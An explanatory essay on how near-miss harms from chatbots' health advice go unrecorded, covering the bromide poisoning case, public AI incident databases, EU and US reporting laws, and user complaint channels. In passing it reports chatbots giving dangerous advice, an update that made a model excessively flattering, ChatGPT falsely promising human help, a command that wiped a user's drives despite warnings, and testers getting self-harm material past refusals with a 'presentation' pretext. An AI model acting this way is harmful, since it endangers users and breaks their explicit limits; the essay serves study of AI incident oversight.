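# How near-miss harms from consumer chatbots can be found and used

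## What a near miss is and why most bad advice leaves no record

Consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions in everyday language, and many people ask them about their health. By July 2026, more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT health questions, up from 230 million in January, according to company figures in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) explained that OpenAI got the January figure by analysing de-identified conversations. The count is rough because it includes questions about wellness as well as illness, and it excludes rival products. Still, if one in a million of these people received a dangerous answer, that would be about 300 people every week.

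*The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), a journal editorial, describes an evaluation of four major chatbots whose dangerous failures included recommending water for infants, leaving out emergency precautions about miscarriage, and calling heartburn probably benign without considering the patient's history. Such an answer may injure someone, or it may do no harm because the reader doubts it, a pharmacist steps in, or the reader is lucky. Safety researchers call the harmless case a near miss, and it seldom enters any public record. Kris Shrishak, a technology-policy researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, observed in *How to deal with an AI near-miss* (2023) that the catalogues of AI incidents rely on media reports. Journalists have little reason to write about a person who got bad advice and was fine.

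### Hazards, near misses and harm events

The vocabulary comes from older safety fields such as nuclear power and aviation. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, adapted it to AI by arranging failures according to how close they come to hurting someone. A hazard is a condition or capability of the system that makes harm possible. For example, a chatbot's tendency to recommend water for infants is a hazard, and testers can find it without involving an infant. Wei and Heim use the term "situation" for a hazard in an environment where it could do damage. The two are nearly the same for a chatbot already open to the public, because users are exposed to every flaw in it, so "hazard" can cover both.

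A near miss is an event in which a real user received an answer that could have caused harm, but no harm followed. In a harm event, the answer did contribute to injury or loss. Wei and Heim add that a near miss generally ends well because of circumstances outside the system's control. The user's scepticism or good luck prevented the injury, not anything the chatbot did. A run of harmless outcomes is therefore weak evidence that the answers were safe.

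"Could have caused harm" is a loose test for a near miss. Almost any inaccurate sentence about medicine could hurt somebody, and a definition that included them all would make the serious cases hard to find. Wei and Heim concede that their definition is not ready for use as it stands. They found no consensus in the literature on what counts as an AI incident, and some definitions leave out near misses altogether. A working scheme would have to say how likely and how serious the averted harm must have been.

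Red-teamers, who attack a system on purpose to expose its flaws, can find hazards before anyone is at risk. But near misses and harm events occur only after a real person has used the system, so laboratory testing cannot count them.

Some near misses with chatbots happen because the user ignores the advice. Santhanam (2025) reported for PBS News, in *Using an AI chatbot for therapy or health advice?*, that Margaret Lozovatsky, chief medical information officer of the American Medical Association, once asked a chatbot how to treat a urinary tract infection and got the answer "Drink urine", which she and her colleagues laughed at. If she was only trying the program out, the episode is more a hazard than a near miss, but it would be a near miss if a patient with an infection had received the same answer. In other cases someone intercepts the advice, as when a pharmacist declines to sell two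 medicines together or a daughter reads the answer over her father's shoulder. An intercepted near miss has at least one witness besides the user, so it is more likely to leave a trace, provided the witness asks where the idea came from.

In the remaining case, the user follows the bad advice and is not hurt. For example, someone takes twice the safe dose of a painkiller for a day and feels well. This is the hardest near miss to discover because the user doesn't know it happened. They may conclude that the advice was good and follow it again.

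### From a bad answer to a database entry

A chatbot failure has to pass through several steps to end up in a public database. Somebody asks a question, and the chatbot gives a bad answer. The person believes it, acts on it, comes into contact with something harmful and is injured. Then someone has to link the injury to the chatbot, and someone has to report it. If half of all cases made it through each of the six steps after the bad answer (an invented figure, for illustration), one in 64 would reach the database.

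One case that did leave a record is that of a 60-year-old man who poisoned himself with bromide. The doctors Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk described it in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, reprints the report almost in full. Bromide salts were once common in sedatives and other over-the-counter remedies. Too much bromide causes bromism, which can bring on confusion, hallucinations, skin eruptions and an unsteady gait, and which may have played a part in up to 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early twentieth century. American regulators ended the use of bromide in medicines between 1975 and 1989, and the illness became rare.

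The man had read about the ill effects of table salt, which is sodium chloride. He had studied nutrition in college and was surprised to find advice only on reducing sodium, so he decided to remove chloride from his diet as a personal experiment. He consulted ChatGPT and, by his own account, read there that bromide can replace chloride.

Nobody outside OpenAI can now say what the man typed or what ChatGPT replied. The doctors did not have the conversation log. From the dates, they inferred that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, versions that OpenAI has long since replaced. They then asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride. The reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why the user wanted to know. This test shows that the hazard exists, but it cannot show what the man read, because replies vary from one occasion to the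 next and depend on what the user wrote earlier.

The uncertainty matters because it affects how serious the program's failure was. The doctors thought the answer had probably concerned another use of bromide, such as cleaning. If so, the man may have misapplied correct chemistry. If earlier messages had made clear that he was talking about food, the failure was far worse. News coverage tended to omit this distinction. Santhanam wrote that ChatGPT had suggested the man eliminate salt and replace it with sodium bromide, whereas in the doctors' account the plan to eliminate chloride was his own.

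Most bad answers go unreported because the user usually can't tell that they are bad, and the only copies are in the user's account and on the company's computers. Tests of chatbots alone are a poor guide to whether users believe the answers. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* cites a trial in which chatbots working alone on medical scenarios reached the right diagnosis 95% of the time, while members of the public who used chatbots on the same scenarios identified the condition in only 35% of cases. The trial concerned good information that failed to get through to people. Presumably some bad information also fails to get through, though the trial did not measure how much.

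Acting on advice takes effort, so many people who get bad advice must never follow it. Supermarkets don't sell sodium bromide alongside salt, so the man had to order it online, which he did before eating it in place of salt for three months. Another person might have forgotten the idea by the next day, or mentioned it to a friend who objected.

Even people who act on bad advice may escape injury. Toxicologists use the word exposure for any contact with a possibly harmful substance, whether or not illness follows, and people can be exposed to a good deal of bromide without becoming ill. *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap* (Rayamajhi, Sharma and Iftikhar, 2023) summarises a 1983 experiment in which Sangster and colleagues gave healthy volunteers up to 9 milligrams of bromide per kilogram of body weight every day for twelve weeks. Their blood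 levels rose to between 340 and 390 milligrams per litre, which Rayamajhi and colleagues place below the toxic range. The man in the chatbot case had a level of 1,700 milligrams per litre after about the same length of time. Someone who used less of the same salt over that period might have felt perfectly well, and no one would have known of the near miss.

He did fall ill, and the link to ChatGPT was still nearly lost. He came to the emergency department saying that his neighbour was poisoning him, and at first he reported taking no medicines or supplements. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. The doctors' lead came from a blood test in which his chloride reading was far above normal but his sodium was not. The standard electrode reacts to bromide as if it were chloride. They consulted the poison centre, a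 telephone service that advises on toxic substances, and together they concluded that bromism was the most likely cause. The doctors learned about ChatGPT only from the patient, after treatment had cleared his mind enough for him to tell them.

Without such testimony, doctors can confirm a poisoning in the laboratory and still not know how it began. Rayamajhi and colleagues treated a man of 82 with hallucinations, repeated falls and a bromide level that measured 1,100 and then 1,600 milligrams per litre, close to that of the younger man. He used an inhaler containing a bromide compound, but a whole bottle of it would have delivered less than one milligram, and they never found the source. The family declined treatment to clear the bromide, and he died at home six weeks after leaving hospital. Nothing in their report suggests that a chatbot was involved.

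The doctors had no duty to publish the case, but bromism is a curiosity and ChatGPT's involvement made it topical. Their article appeared on 5 August 2025, and the press took it up. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to the terms of service, under which the company's services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The case became known because the man was ill enough to spend three weeks in hospital, his laboratory result was strange, he recovered and talked, and his doctors chose to publish. A man who had only insomnia and a rash, and gave up his salt substitute after a month, would have met none of these conditions.

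Cases that drop out before the injury are near misses, and those that drop out afterwards are harm events missing from the record. People who speak of under-reporting, the share of real events that never reach a given record, usually mean the missing harm events. Under-reporting is greater for near misses, because people normally look for a cause only after an injury.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

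The bromide case is a poisoning with a substance that a laboratory can measure. In much bad medical advice, though, the chatbot reassures a person who needs urgent help. The harmful act is then staying at home, and any injury comes from the illness itself, so there is no purchase for a shopkeeper to question and no foreign chemical in the blood. If a patient dies of untreated diabetes, the death looks like any other death from diabetes unless a relative happens to know about the chat on the patient's phone.

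An independent evaluation of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI introduced in January 2026, found that it rated 52% of emergency scenarios as less urgent than they were. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* lists asthma attacks, respiratory failure and diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood) among the cases that the system often rated as able to wait. Its recommendations also became less urgent when the scenario included friends or family who played the symptoms down. Relatives, who are among the people best placed to intercept bad advice, could therefore help to cause it. The 52% comes from test scenarios for one product as it stood in early 2026, so it does not measure how often real emergencies went wrong. Some real patients given the same answer would have gone to hospital anyway, out of fear or because they got worse.

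A false alarm is the opposite error, in which an answer sends someone to emergency help they don't need. The patient loses money and time, worries needlessly, and takes up staff whom someone else may need. The visit does leave a hospital record, but it looks like an ordinary visit in which the doctors found nothing wrong, and few people would think to call it an AI failure.

A developer can reduce missed dangers by accepting more false alarms, and vice versa. A chatbot that told every user to call an ambulance would miss no dangers but would be useless. An under-triage rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, and a company that learned only of its missed dangers might correct them by frightening users who are not in danger.

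### Why safety fields study near misses, and how far the ratios can be trusted

Industries with long experience of accidents collect near misses because serious accidents are too rare and too damaging to be the only source of lessons. A near miss can expose the same weakness without anyone being hurt. It can also show what prevented the harm, and Shrishak wants AI developers to learn from that, using aviation's confidential reporting system as a guide.

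Near misses are thought to be very common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate by Shojania and colleagues that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm events. If the same pattern held for chatbots, there would be many near misses for each known injury.

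That condition is doubtful, and Wei and Heim make the comparison only conditionally. The figures also differ widely. The hospital numbers give between four and five harmless incidents for each harmful one if minor injuries count as harm, and more than 80 if only major injuries count. The other estimate is 300. The hospital percentages cover only the incidents that people reported, so they reflect the staff's reporting habits as well as the dangers of the ward. There is also no reason to expect the same ratio across activities. A wrong answer about insulin doses will hurt a larger share of those who follow it than a wrong answer about face cream, so the ratio for a chatbot would shift whenever its users began asking about different things.

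A deeper objection is that minor and severe events involving chatbots may have different causes. Wei and Heim cite research that reducing near misses can also reduce harm events, but this may not apply if the causes differ. Advice to drink urine is so absurd that hardly anyone would take it, whereas an assurance that a dangerous symptom can wait until Monday is quite believable. Lozovatsky made a similar point to PBS, saying that the danger lies in questions where the user cannot easily tell that the answer is wrong. Absurd answers might then account for most near misses and believable ones for most deaths, so a company could halve its near misses by removing the absurd answers without preventing any deaths.

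The objection is a reason not to multiply known injuries by 300, or to treat a falling count of near misses as proof of progress. It is a much weaker reason not to study individual near misses. If a chatbot tells a patient that ketoacidosis can wait, and her sister drives her to hospital anyway, the case reveals a fault that could kill the next patient, whatever the ratio turns out to be.

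## What AI incident databases and legal reporting duties leave out

Three large public collections of AI failure reports allow at least some harmless events under their definitions, but they draw mainly on news stories. The AI Incident Database can accept a case in which a patient's sister overrules a chatbot and drives the patient to hospital, but only if somebody has published an account of it. That condition excludes most near misses. Most statutory reporting duties start at serious injury or catastrophe, so they don't cover harmless events, however well documented.

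### How an event enters each database

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide how to handle it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires that the source describe a specific event, that the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system, that somebody suffered harm or came credibly close to it, and that the evidence support the essential facts. If the event is new, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, assigns a date, and labels the developer, the deployer (whoever put the system to use), the harmed or nearly harmed party, and the system. Editors add later articles about the same event to the same record. They do not rule on whether each claim is true, so many titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

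Most reports come from a small group. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, and anonymous contributors sent in the rest. Most contributors submit articles about incidents that they come across, though some also run searches. McGregor, a co-author of the study, directs the organisation behind the database. Much of what is known about the database comes from the people who run it, and they are frank about its gaps.

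The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has almost entirely automated its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-monitoring service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter. A small model discards what seems irrelevant, and a larger one rechecks the rest. The models also classify each article separately and give the event the majority label, so if two out of three articles about a supposed incident describe only a hazard, the event becomes a hazard. Another model uses three articles to write the summary and label the severity of the harm. The document gives inconsistent figures for how many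 of the roughly 1,000 AI events a day are classified as incidents or hazards, with around ten in one place and thirty in another.

The AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) relies on curators, as the AI Incident Database does. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) describes it as centred on the people affected, including those who never used the system, and credits it with more than 2,000 incidents. The repository also includes controversies. The paper gathers 9,705 entries from all three collections and represents each by a single media article, which suggests how heavily these collections depend on the press.

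Incident totals depend on who is counting. In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged all three collections in September 2026, removed duplicates, and dropped OECD records in which no harm had occurred. That left 9,001 incidents since 2016, 6,129 of them from the OECD monitor. The screening made sense in a study of harm, but it would also have removed any near misses the monitor had recorded. None of these totals gives separate figures for near misses or for bad advice from chatbots.

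### Which near misses the definitions admit

The AI Incident Database counts an alleged "harm or near harm event" as an incident. Atherton and McGregor explain that near harm requires a chain of events that could readily have led to harm if something independent of the system had not stopped it. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't, because its safeguard worked. A cloned-voice scam also qualifies if a bank employee stops the customer from sending money and a source documents both the scam and the intervention.

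Intercepted near misses therefore count, whether the person who intervenes is the bank employee or a pharmacist who refuses to sell a dangerous combination of medicines. But the editors usually treat an incorrect chatbot answer that nobody relied on as a product error or an "issue", their word for a risk without a qualifying event. This rule excludes the patient who reads bad advice and ignores it. Popular chatbots must produce enormous numbers of wrong answers, and a database of all of them would be unreadable. But the rule also leaves out cases in which only the user's own judgement prevented harm, and the next user may lack that judgement.

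A person who takes twice the safe dose of a painkiller on a chatbot's advice, and feels well, is harder to classify. This user did rely on the answer, but the examples in the guide do not settle whether a healthy liver counts as something external that prevented the harm. An editor could argue for including the case, because Atherton and McGregor, in discussing attempted hacking, allow that an "independent circumstance" may be what averted the harm.

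The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it led to actual harm, meaning injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard. This definition is broader than "hazard" in the sense of a flaw in the system, because it also covers near misses. The sister's drive to the hospital and a researcher's warning about a weakness in a model would both count as hazards. The monitor's 5,312 hazards are therefore not a count of near misses, and getting one would mean going back to the articles.

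The AI Incident Database has a similar mixed category, "issues", which it added alongside incidents after its editors had worked through more than 2,000 reports. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues describe issues as often "incidents waiting to happen" and say that the editors intend to bring the category into line with the OECD's hazards. They also describe a labelling scheme from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, that separates harm events, near misses and issues, as a count of near misses would need to do. At the time, however, annotators had applied the scheme to only 214 of the database's roughly 750 incidents, and they did not always agree.

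### How much the news misses

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database. The database's definition of an incident matters only at the last one. Near misses usually fail at the first because there is no harm to detect, which is the main reason to think that looser rules would change little.

The filters also favour certain harms. By the same account, events are most likely to be included if they are sudden, dramatic, new, clearly due to AI, and happen to English speakers with the means to complain, while quiet harms to people in poorer countries are the least likely to be included. These biases also affect counts over time. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, including health, and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A theme's share may grow because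 the danger is growing or because editors have become more interested in it.

A case study by Mengesha and colleagues gives some idea of how much is missing. They asked in how many conversations where American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. This question covers both near misses and harm events because it concerns the chatbot's reply, not what happened afterwards. A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Of the twelve, six concerned individuals, three reported safety tests, and three were composite stories about a general problem. The model's estimate of the number of harms rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, almost entirely because of two of the composite stories. The search of the OECD monitor produced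 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and composites.

Mengesha and colleagues then estimated the true number from company figures. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and had published how often its models gave undesired replies in difficult conversations of this kind. The researchers applied both rates to the estimated number of Americans using any chatbot. This gave roughly 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, with undesired replies in 2.4 million of them, and 12 million in 2025, with undesired replies in 4 million.

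The figure of 4 million is probably too high because it applies OpenAI's failure rates, which came from conversations the company described as challenging, to every relevant conversation and to rival products. An undesired reply is also not necessarily dangerous. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, chatbots would still have given 40,000 undesired replies in 2025, compared with six individual cases in one database and three in the other.

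The same exercise shows why a rising number of entries is weak evidence that a product is getting worse. The estimated number of bad replies grew by about two thirds while their share fell from 60% to about a third, because use grew faster than the replies improved. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating". Allowing for error in their inputs, they estimated a 58.6% probability of this pattern, a 9.8% probability that both use and the rate of harm were rising, and a 31.6% probability that at least one of the two trends was too flat to classify.

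Even when researchers set out to include near misses, they can also struggle to distinguish them reliably from cases of actual harm. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC repository and 47 from the AI Incident Database. They included both cases in which a child had plausibly come to harm and cases with a "credible worst-case risk" of harm. They flagged cases where the reporting could not confirm that harm had fully materialised. Two team members coded the incidents independently, and the researchers checked agreement on a random sample of 150. Agreement on the flag was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the researchers advise readers to treat the flag as indicative only.

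The flag can also mark both a child who escaped harm and a child whose fate the journalist never learned. A coder could tell these cases apart only if someone had followed up with the child, which journalists writing about AI products rarely do.

Jiao and colleagues found that the harms clustered around how children are depicted, their dignity and their psychological health, and that failures of deployment, governance and misuse accompanied these harms more often than defects in the model did. This pattern certainly holds for what newspapers print about children and AI, and it may also hold for children's lives. A wrong answer about a toddler's fever that a parent disregarded would not have reached the sample. One of their cases shows another way a near miss can go unrecorded. An AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed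 the student. The researchers correctly coded the event as a loss of rights and freedoms, but it was arguably also a near miss for a shooting. A record organised around the harm that occurred has no obvious place to note a worse harm that was avoided.

### What an entry lacks

Suppose that a near miss does get into a database. An engineer who wanted to fix the fault would find little to work with.

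Incident records usually leave out the conversation. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that public databases rarely contain sensitive material because they depend on voluntary contributions. They write about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, and want investigators to have activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools. For a chatbot that only answers questions, the user's messages and the replies would be the most important part of the log. In the bromide case, the key question was whether the man had told ChatGPT that he was talking about food.

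Entries often name a product but not the version that was running, even though a company can change a chatbot's behaviour overnight. Ezell and colleagues recall that on 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and agreeable, and that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. The update might explain why a user got false reassurance about chest pain that week, but it could not explain the same reassurance in March. An entry that gave only "ChatGPT" and an approximate date would not allow anyone to distinguish the two cases. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against assuming that a product is technically the same from one year to the next.

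A description of 500 characters also has no room for the user's circumstances. A dose that is harmless to a large, healthy adult may be dangerous to someone with kidney disease, so a reader who doesn't know the user's age, weight and medical history can't judge how close the user came to harm. The editors have good reason to leave out details that might identify a private person, and they prefer to label the victim by group, but a pharmacologist can't assess the danger from a label such as "chatbot users".

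The outcome is a particular problem for near misses, because an event can be called a near miss only if it is known that no harm followed. The effects of a poisoning may take days to appear. The OECD monitor adds articles to an event for only four days and is likely to treat a later article as a separate event. The AI Incident Database lets editors add reports at any time, but someone has to write and submit them.

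An incident entry cannot show how often a chatbot gives harmful answers, because it has no denominator. One dangerous answer about insulin might be one of ten answers or one of ten million, and only the company knows how many people asked the question. Atherton and McGregor say that incident counts should not be treated as comparative safety rates without that figure.

Compulsory reporting would fill some of these gaps but not all. Paeth and colleagues note that companies may keep inadequate logs or lose them, and that nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI system. For example, the person who took the double dose might have misread the packet and taken it anyway.

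### What the law makes companies report

Allmendinger and colleagues found that the organisations responsible for AI systems had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in the study. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at the US standards agency, McGregor (2026) suggested that companies rarely volunteer this information because the records of accidents and malfunctions they need to improve their products also bear on their liability for those products.

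Several laws now impose reporting duties on AI companies. The table shows how each applies when a user follows a chatbot's wrong dosing answer and is unharmed.

| Duty | Who reports | What they must report | The harmless dosing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Serious incidents | Not reportable |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU AI Office | Serious incidents | Not reportable |
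| California's SB 53 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | Not reportable |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | Not reportable |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Yearly number of referrals to crisis services, from July 2027 | Not reportable |
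| US medical device rules | Manufacturers of devices | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | Possibly reportable, if the chatbot were a device |
| US securities rules | Companies registered with the securities regulator | Risks important to investors | Not reportable as a single event |

The European Union's reporting duties leave out near misses because the AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which harm has occurred, such as a death or serious damage to a person's health. Article 73 also covers only high-risk systems, which are those that have a use listed in the Act or belong to a regulated product such as a medical device. A general chatbot would not normally qualify. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, but near misses would be left out whenever the rules took effect. The public would learn little even about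 injuries, because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, the reports go to different parts of the EU system and nobody is obliged to combine or publish them.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their products perform after release, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes a similar commitment for the largest developers. A diligent company might well find near misses this way. However, neither text prescribes a method of analysis, and the company can keep its findings internal unless they amount to a serious incident.

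California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address larger-scale harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A wrong dosing answer that killed one person would fall far below that threshold. Mengesha and colleagues observe that neither law requires companies to make their incident reports public. In May 2026, they knew of no jurisdiction outside the EU, California and New York that required AI-specific incident reports.

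SB 243 is closer to everyday chatbots because it covers companions designed to meet a user's social needs. But the yearly figure it requires is the number of times an operator referred users to crisis services, which counts occasions when the safeguard operated. An operator would report zero whether its chatbot missed every sign of distress or its users were never in distress.

The American rules for medical devices come closest to covering a dosing error that harmed no one. A manufacturer must report any malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it recurred. This is nearly a definition of a near miss, and a dangerous dosing answer might well meet it, although lawyers could dispute whether a chatbot that gives a wrong answer has malfunctioned.

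These rules may not apply to general-purpose chatbots at all. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces them, decides whether a product is a device largely by its intended use, and OpenAI's terms of service disclaim diagnosis and treatment. The disclaimer doesn't settle the matter, because the FDA can also consider how a company promotes its product. In practice, though, general-purpose chatbots have remained outside the system. Mengesha and colleagues report that by May 2026 the FDA had not approved any AI chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental health disorder, while consumers were using general-purpose chatbots as health tools by default. Disclaiming medical use therefore helps keep a chatbot outside the system most likely to collect reports of medical failures that caused no harm.

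Securities law reaches more companies, but its disclosure rules concern risks to investors. To test how well these disclosures capture AI failures, Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with what the companies involved had told shareholders before and afterwards, using 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Language models sorted the incidents and the passages in the filings into 24 kinds of risk, and their labels agreed closely with those of a human coder on samples of 100. In half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that kind of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing. The filings covered 67% of incidents in which a system failed, made an error or came under attack, but only 2% of those that damaged society more broadly, for instance by degrading the news people rely on.

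Bad advice is among the better-covered harms, but the coverage is thin. A filing counts as covering an incident if it mentions the right kind of risk, and almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. The incident counts as covered because Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about risks of that type. Only 1% of incidents led a company to revise its warning to refer to the event. An investor who read every filing would learn that chatbots can be wrong, but almost nothing about specific errors.

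Allmendinger and colleagues cite proposals to go further by having developers report safety-critical information to government or having companies disclose incidents in the filings they use for significant current events. Whether such a duty covered near misses would depend on what triggered it. A rule triggered only by injury would miss them, as the AI Act does, while one modelled on the device rules would cover failures that could injure the next person. The company would still have to hear about the failure, and a user who took the wrong dose and felt well has no reason to complain.

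## Reports and complaints from users

Someone who notices that a chatbot has given bad advice can report it inside the chatbot, complain to a regulator, or fill in a public form that can send one report to several organisations. These routes do not rely on journalists, so they could pick up near misses that never reach the incident databases. But they all depend on the user realising that something went wrong.

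### Reporting an answer to the company

OpenAI says users can report a ChatGPT answer by tapping the thumbs-down symbol below it, tapping "Select an issue", choosing "Safety or Legal concern" and following the prompts. They can also use a web form to report conversations and other content that may break the law or the company's terms of use. OpenAI's Model Quality team may review what users send in, and may add filters to stop ChatGPT from relying on an unreliable source.

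The button sits under a particular answer, so OpenAI can presumably find the exact wording and the messages that led up to it, neither of which the doctors in the bromide case had. With web forms, the reporter has to do more of this work. Mistral AI, a French chatbot company, requires the full web address of the reported content, and users also choose a category and describe the problem. Sometimes someone other than the user can make the report. OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* explains that people can report a shared ChatGPT conversation without signing in. A relative or pharmacist who had stopped a user from following bad advice could do this, but only if the user had shared the conversation.

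Such forms suit offensive or illegal material better than believable but dangerous advice. Mistral's categories include harmful speech, violence and terrorism, and the company tells users who are unsure to pick the closest one. Calmly worded advice to take the wrong dose of insulin doesn't resemble any of those. Wei and Heim write that some developers have no channel for users to report harm, and that existing forms don't always record what harm or event took place. If users can't report on the form whether they followed the advice and what happened next, the company can't tell a near miss from a harm event, even with a complete copy of the conversation.

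Users who file reports may also hear nothing back. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, tested the web form that OpenAI offers European users under the EU's Digital Services Act. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how its researchers opened an account as Mimi, a 13-year-old girl from Dublin, and held two conversations with ChatGPT-5, one about self-harm and suicide and the other about eating disorders. When the chatbot did not readily comply, they sometimes wrote that the material was for a presentation. Its replies included fictional suicide notes and instructions for extreme dieting.

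The next day, the researchers reported the 20 most harmful replies individually, then watched Mimi's inbox for two weeks. OpenAI answered once, after seven days, without identifying which report it was answering, addressing the harmful content or offering a next step. CCDH's account includes no comment from OpenAI on the test. The results came out while the European Commission was considering whether to impose stricter duties on ChatGPT (Brandstätter, 2025, *ChatGPT's reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*).

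The test measured only replies, so OpenAI could have read and acted on all 20 reports without writing back. One account's reports from a single day are also a small sample, and the conversations were staged, so they revealed hazards rather than near misses. Still, silence probably discourages reports of near misses more than reports of injuries, because an injured user may want compensation or an apology and keep pursuing the complaint, while someone who came to no harm is mostly doing the company a favour.

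### Complaining to a regulator

In the United States, consumers can complain about a chatbot to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Gizmodo's *'This Was Trauma by Simulation'* covers the 93 complaints about ChatGPT from roughly the year to August 2025, which Gizmodo obtained through a freedom of information request. Some people couldn't cancel a subscription, and others had lost money to fake ChatGPT sites. A few complained about bad instructions, including feeding advice that made a puppy sick and washing-machine cleaning advice that left someone with burning skin.

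Gizmodo did not sort all 93 complaints by severity, but it printed eight of the most disturbing. Six of these allege serious psychological or medical harm. One user in Virginia reported going without sleep for more than 24 hours, believing that assassins were hunting them. Another in Pennsylvania reported that their blood pressure rose dangerously while they waited for human help that ChatGPT had falsely promised. The other two complaints concern a researcher's conversation about AI ethics and an alleged theft of ideas. At least six of the 93 complaints therefore allege serious harm, or seven if the complaint about burning skin is included. Gizmodo could not verify any of them because the FTC had removed identifying details.

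FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, later obtained a broader set of records. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* counted about 200 complaints against AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The FTC keeps them in Consumer Sentinel, a database it shares with other law enforcement agencies. FTC staff use the complaints to decide what to investigate and to warn the public about fraud, but do not respond to each one. Many of the complaints that FedScoop (2025) published in full concern billing, lost access and privacy. In one of the more serious complaints, a user in Taiwan said a command from ChatGPT had wiped his external drives, including evidence for a lawsuit, even though he had repeatedly warned it not to do anything destructive.

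Complainants write in their own words, so the amount of detail varies widely. One user in Washington state gave the date, the model and the length of the conversation, which ran to 71 exchanges in about 57 minutes. During it, ChatGPT first assured the user that they were not hallucinating and later took it back. However, the end of the complaint describes it as testimony "from within the system itself", which suggests that ChatGPT wrote at least part of it. Distressed users may well delete the best evidence before anyone asks for it. One parent was so disturbed by a conversation after their son's funeral that they deleted the app and every chat, keeping only screenshots.

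A mother in Utah made the complaint that comes closest to a near miss. She told the FTC that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his prescribed medication. It is not clear from the summary whether he stopped, and someone would have had to call her back to find out. The advice was a near miss if he kept taking the medication, but it may have contributed to harm if he stopped and got worse. She had not contacted OpenAI because she couldn't find a phone number.

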